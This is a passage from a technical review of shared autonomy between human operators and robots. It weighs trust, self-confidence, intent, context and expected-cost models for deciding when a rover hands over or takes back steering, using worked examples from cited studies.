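The correlation can be low across people but stronger within each person. Suppose one operator usually rates their trust at 0.9 and takes over when it falls to 0.8, while another usually rates it at 0.5 and takes over at 0.4. Trust predicts both operators' takeovers perfectly, yet the more trusting operator doesn't take over less often. The review is therefore stronger evidence against a shared trust threshold than against a personal model such as OPTIMo.

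*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, also found no link between trust and how people used automation. Seventeen military aviators did four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation available for each. The automation was right either 70% or 90% of the time. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how they used it (all p > 0.48).

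Task type and workload did predict use of the automation. Aviators were more likely to switch it on themselves for fast-changing tasks such as tracking, and more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but it detected the effects of task and workload, which suggests that they mattered more.

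Trust and use of autonomy appear to have moved in opposite directions in part of Desai's slalom data. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the runs in which reliability dropped. After each wrong turn, participants heard a warning with the number of wrong turns so far, yet only 39 of the 400 mode switches followed a warning. Among people who switched after a warning, those who had heard more warnings reported lower trust (r = −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (r = 0.42).

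Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people who faced repeated failures couldn't distinguish the robot's mistakes from their own, and settled for the easier autonomous mode. Part of the pattern may arise because the count of warnings restarted at every switch, so people who stayed in autonomous mode had more time to accumulate them. Either way, a robot that gave up control because these operators distrusted it would have gone against their choices, though perhaps to their benefit.

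Operators can also improve their choices without a change in trust. Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans* summarises a later experiment that compared 16 people who got feedback from the robot while operating it with 12 from an earlier experiment who got none. Those with feedback allocated control better, but their trust was no different. They also had a higher workload and switched modes more often. The group with feedback was 15 years younger on average, which confounds the comparison, and according to the project's report on Grantome, feedback can improve trust. Still, if a rover's display improved its operator's choices without changing trust, a rover that monitored only trust would not detect the improvement.

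### When self-confidence is low

The game data also test the old idea that people use automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, which Lee and Moray's plant operators tended to do. The model by Williams and colleagues gives these chances that a player switches on the assistant:

| Trust | Self-confidence | Chance of using the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 89% |
| Low | High | 10% |
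| High | Low | About 50% |
| Low | Low | 51% |

Trust strongly affects whether confident players use the assistant, but it has almost no effect on other players. Subtracting self-confidence from trust hides this pattern. A player who rates both at 80 and one who rates both at 20 each have a difference of zero, but the first is far more likely to use the assistant. Such cases may be common, because the two ratings tended to rise and fall together.

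Given one round in which a player used the assistant and one in which a player did not, the full model gives the first a higher chance of use 72% of the time. Predicting from the difference between trust and self-confidence is right 58% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The gap probably overstates the model's advantage. Williams and colleagues calculated the 72% on the same players they had used to fit the model's 152 parameters, whereas the subtraction has no parameters to fit. A separate check found little overfitting, though. Williams and colleagues also labelled the hidden trust states by assuming that higher trust goes with more use, so the strong link among confident players partly follows from that assumption. The helper rescales mouse movements, so the results may not carry over to a robot that can drive into a ditch.

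If the pattern holds for robots, a trust estimate would be least useful with operators who doubt their own driving. Their decisions to take over would be close to random, whatever level of trust the rover estimated. Risk and workload make these decisions even harder to predict, as the driving study by Jeevanandam and Jain showed when it separated the influence of both factors from that of trust.

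### What an estimate adds to the takeovers themselves

A robot that infers trust from takeovers may be adding an unnecessary step. Unless the operator also gives ratings or presses buttons, the trust estimate contains no information beyond what is in the joystick log and the performance record. A designer who wants to predict the next takeover could use those records directly.

A robot can keep a record of the operator's past behavior without a hidden trust variable, although the usual argument for such a variable is that it gives the robot a memory. Suppose two operators have both left the joystick alone for a minute, but one of them took over five times in the ten minutes before. A running average of takeovers would distinguish them, as would a trust estimate. Kaniarasu and colleagues propose two simple measures of lost trust that a robot can also log without a model of trust: the number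 of warnings before a switch and the time from the latest warning to the switch.

A designer can test whether the trust estimate is useful by comparing two models that predict takeovers in new sessions. The first uses recent takeovers, performance and the state of the track, and the second uses the same data plus the trust estimate. If the second predicts no better, the estimate only adds complexity. Including the operator's trust ratings could well change the result, because an operator may report doubts some time before reaching for the joystick.

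### Why ignoring trust can fail

The four cases left out what a distrustful operator does when the rover keeps control. The cost of 1 point for a capable rover assumes that the operator lets it drive. Suppose the operator takes over with probability r, and a sudden takeover costs 3 points more than a planned one. Leaving the capable rover in control then costs:

(1 − r) · 1 + r · (7 + 3) = 1 + 9 · r

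When r is above two-thirds, this is more than the 7 points for giving the operator the steering in advance. If the operator is almost certain to intervene, the capable rover should let them drive, even though it is the better driver.

Operators can also stop using the autonomy, as the workers at Fukushima did. Ranes and colleagues found that how long aviators kept the automation on was more strongly linked to switching it on themselves than to accepting a prompt. A sceptical operator may therefore use a rover's autonomy less if the rover imposes it than if the rover waits for the operator to choose it.

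This argument supports predicting overrides, which depend on more than trust. A second argument supports using trust itself. Lee and See point out that trust guides people when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for them to fully understand the automation. An operator may correctly sense that the rover is wrong without being able to explain why. They can see that the "edge" ahead is a puddle, and may remember that the same bend flooded last spring.

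Trust can then serve as evidence about capability. Suppose the rover is incapable on 20% of stretches. Its operator distrusts it on 80% of those and on 20% of the rest. When the operator is distrustful, the chance that the rover is incapable is:

0.2 · 0.8 / (0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.2) = 50%

The rover would now lose 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 20 = 10.5 points on average by driving, so the operator should steer. If the operator is a poor judge who distrusts the rover on 50% of the bad stretches and 40% of the good ones, distrust raises the chance that the stretch is bad only from 20% to 24%. The rover would then lose 5.5 points on average by driving, and it should keep driving. The rover should therefore give more weight to distrust from operators whose doubts have proved right before.

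### Confidence, intent and context at the same bend

Suppose the rover is approaching the bend beside the ditch in the rain. The operator sees on the video that its camera has locked on to the rim of a puddle, and no longer trusts the rover. A rule based on trust would correctly give the operator the steering. Rules based on other signals can choose differently.

Roehr and Shi use the robot's confidence in itself. Their robot may act autonomously as long as:

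κ > 1 − τ

Here κ is the robot's estimate that it will succeed at the current task, based on its experience, its hardware and software diagnostics, and its progress so far. τ is trust, simplified to the robot's success rate at that autonomy level. A rover with a τ of 0.9 needs a confidence above 0.1, while one with a τ of 0.4 needs more than 0.6. Trust therefore sets the confidence threshold before the task begins, and changes in confidence during the task determine when the robot asks for help.

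A new robot has little history, so the formula mixes its success rate with a prior value. If the designer requires 100 runs and the rover has completed 40 with a success rate of 90%, a prior of 0.5 gives τ = 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.66.

This rule can fail at the bend in two ways. The software detects a clear edge, so its confidence may stay high. Even if its confidence falls to 0.15, a τ of 0.9 from dry tracks still lets the rover continue. Roehr and Shi let the success rate depend on the environment, so the rover could keep a separate record for wet tracks. They tested the rule only in a simulation, in which random events lowered the robot's confidence.

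An operator who wants to go somewhere else poses a different problem, and a measure of intent addresses it. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, built a robot arm that infers which object its operator wants from the direction of the joystick and from where the operator is looking. It keeps a probability for each object and calculates how uncertain the whole set is:

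uncertainty = −Σ b · log(b) / log(n)

The b values are the probabilities of the n objects. The result is 1 when all the objects are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The operator's command is weighted by this result, and the robot's movement toward the likely goals by one minus the result.

Suppose the rover comes to a fork, with the track on the right and a dripping valve on the left:

| Probability of the valve | Weight of the operator's command |
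|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

As the operator looks at the valve and steers left, the rover starts helping them reach it. Under OPTIMo, the same joystick use would count as a sign of lost trust.

In the experiment, 20 people picked items out of a container with this arm and with two others that based their help on distance to the objects. Retrieving an item took 4.4 seconds on average with the intent-based arm, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with the others. People also used at least 60% less joystick input with the intent-based arm. They felt about as much in control as they did with the better of the two alternatives, although the intent-based arm did much more of the work.

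Some of the advantage probably came from helping early. The better alternative left the operator in full control until the arm was close to the object, although it was given the target in advance. The arm was also good at reaching for objects, so uncertainty about the goal was the main obstacle. At the flooded bend, the rover may infer with certainty that its operator wants to follow the track and still be unable to follow it. Allocating control by intent would then give nearly all the steering to the rover, when the operator should have it.

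In *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), operators used two magnets to guide a robot 4 millimetres long through a model of branching blood vessels. A neural network set the machine's share of control for each magnet, up to a maximum of 90%, using camera images, the force of the operator's grip and the robot's distance from the vessel walls. Before each session, the researchers recorded the operator's resting grip and a deliberate "override" grip, so operators could signal directly that they wanted control by squeezing.

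Eight people did three tasks under each of four conditions. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Control | Time | Collisions per trial | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 22.5 s | 2.24 | 6.7 |
| Machine's share fixed at 50% | 21.6 s | 1.92 | 5.8 |
| 70%, then manual near the target | 19.4 s | 1.65 | 5.0 |
| Share set by the network | 13.7 s | 0.45 | 3.2 |

These are large improvements for a small study, but they may have come simply from the network giving a capable machine more control. A fixed share of control equal to the network's average would have been a stricter comparison.

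The network learned from 5,000 video frames for which three researchers had scored how much control the machine should have. It therefore reproduces their judgement, whether or not that judgement minimises collisions. For the rover, such a network could learn that a wet bend, a nearby ditch and a tight grip on the joystick call for manual steering, but only if the people scoring the video had recognised the puddle.

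### Expected cost and the chance of an override

A designer still has to convert confidence, intent and context into a decision. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) do this with expected costs in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. In their framework, Flip-Team, either the human or the robot is in control at any one time. The human can override the robot, and the robot can ask the human to take over.

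The model compares the expected future cost with each side in control. It adds a switching cost h for the human's action and a for the robot's. It also includes the override propensity p, the probability that the human really does step in when the robot hasn't asked. If V_R and V_H are the expected costs with the robot and the human in control, the options while the robot is driving are:

- carry on: V_R
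- rely on the human to override: p · V_H + (1 − p) · V_R + h
- hand over by agreement: V_H + h + a

Suppose the rover has a 13% chance of ending up in the ditch at the flooded bend, so V_R is 13 points, while V_H is 7 as before. With h at 3 and a at 2, the best option depends on how likely the operator is to step in:

| Option | Cost if p is 80% | Cost if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 13 | 13 |
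| Rely on an override | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| Hand over by agreement | 12 | 12 |

The rover can skip the request and leave the alert operator to take over, but it has to ask the passive one. If that operator were passive because they trusted the rover, a trust rule would do the reverse, since it keeps the rover driving when trust is high.

Relying on an override is worth considering only if it can beat both alternatives. Comparing it with carrying on gives V_R − V_H > h / p. Comparing it with an agreed handover gives V_R − V_H < a / (1 − p). Both conditions can hold only when:

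p ≥ h / (h + a)

With these costs, the threshold is 60%. Below that, the designer should use an alert or a request rather than count on the operator to notice.

(The switching conditions printed in the paper don't match its own costs when p is below this threshold. If V_R were 11 and p were 30%, they would call for a handover costing 12 points, when carrying on costs 11. Comparing the options directly avoids the problem.)

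When the human is driving, control returns to the robot only if the robot's cost is lower than the human's by more than the two switching costs combined. On the dry track, a capable rover costs 1 point and the switch costs 5, for a total of 6 against the operator's 7, so the rover should get the steering back. If the operator's steering effort cost 2 points instead of 4, the operator's total would be 5, and the operator should keep the steering.

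Banik and Hovakimyan tested the framework on a simulated drone descending to a set height, with a second controller standing in for the human:

| Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 |
| Robot always in control | 45.6 |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 |

Flip-Team saved 6% compared with the human and 11% compared with the robot. The paper's conclusion gives much larger savings, which its results don't support. Switching on error alone did worse than never switching, which is a warning about simple performance triggers. But the human was simulated, and the software had access to the simulated human's override propensity at every step.

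With real operators, the robot would have to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan propose a running average of observed overrides:

new p = λ · old p + (1 − λ) · (1 if the operator overrides, otherwise 0)

If p starts at 0.50 and λ is 0.9, one override raises p to 0.55, and one step without an override lowers it to 0.45. This is far simpler than estimating trust, but if the rover drives perfectly for an hour, an alert operator has no reason to override it, and p falls almost to zero. The rover would then treat the operator as unlikely to step in when needed. It should update p only when a takeover was called for, such as during a drift toward the ditch, and it needs some measure of its own driving to recognise those moments.

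Flip-Team doesn't model trust, though Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that trust influences p. It also needs good cost estimates. Software that mistakes a puddle for the edge of the track may estimate the 13% risk at the bend as 1%.

### A smaller role for trust

Since operators and software make different mistakes, a rover can use the operator's trust alongside an estimate of its own capability. The estimate would set a target for the rover's share of control, and trust would limit how much of that share the rover takes. The rover would then drive only if trust and estimated capability are both high enough, whereas the opposite design would let it drive if either is.

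To compare the designs, suppose that trust and the capability estimate are each right on 80% of stretches, and that their errors are independent. With the costs from the four cases, the average stretch costs:

| Rule | Ditch costs 100 points | Ditch costs 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one signal | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Rover drives if either signal favours it | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Rover drives only if both favour it | 4.0 | 8.3 |

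Requiring trust as well as capability means that an incapable rover drives on 4% of bad stretches instead of 20%, but the operator steers unnecessarily on 36% of good stretches instead of 20%. The requirement is therefore worthwhile beside a deep ditch or at the gate where staff walk, but not on an empty track with soft verges. It gives less protection if the trust and capability signals tend to be wrong at the same time, for example because the operator and the software rely on the same blurry video.

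Trust can also set how quickly control shifts, while capability determines the direction. Suppose the track has dried and the rover's target share of control rises from 20% to 80%. The rover could take over the extra share within a minute if the operator trusts it, or add 10 percentage points after each bend the operator has watched it take well if the operator is sceptical. Reductions in the rover's share should not wait for trust to fall. If the rover measures that its wheels are slipping, it should slow down at once, however much the operator trusts it.

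The rover has good reason to offer an explanation when the operator's apparent trust doesn't match its performance. If it has measured its position accurately for the last kilometre but the operator still keeps a hand on the joystick, the rover could show the line it plans to steer. Li and Zhang's robots used explanations similarly to repair trust. If the operator is relaxed but the edge detection is failing, the rover should warn them. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing, because constant feedback adds to the operator's workload. When the rover is capable but the operator doubts it, a short explanation at the start of the round may therefore be better than continuous explanation.
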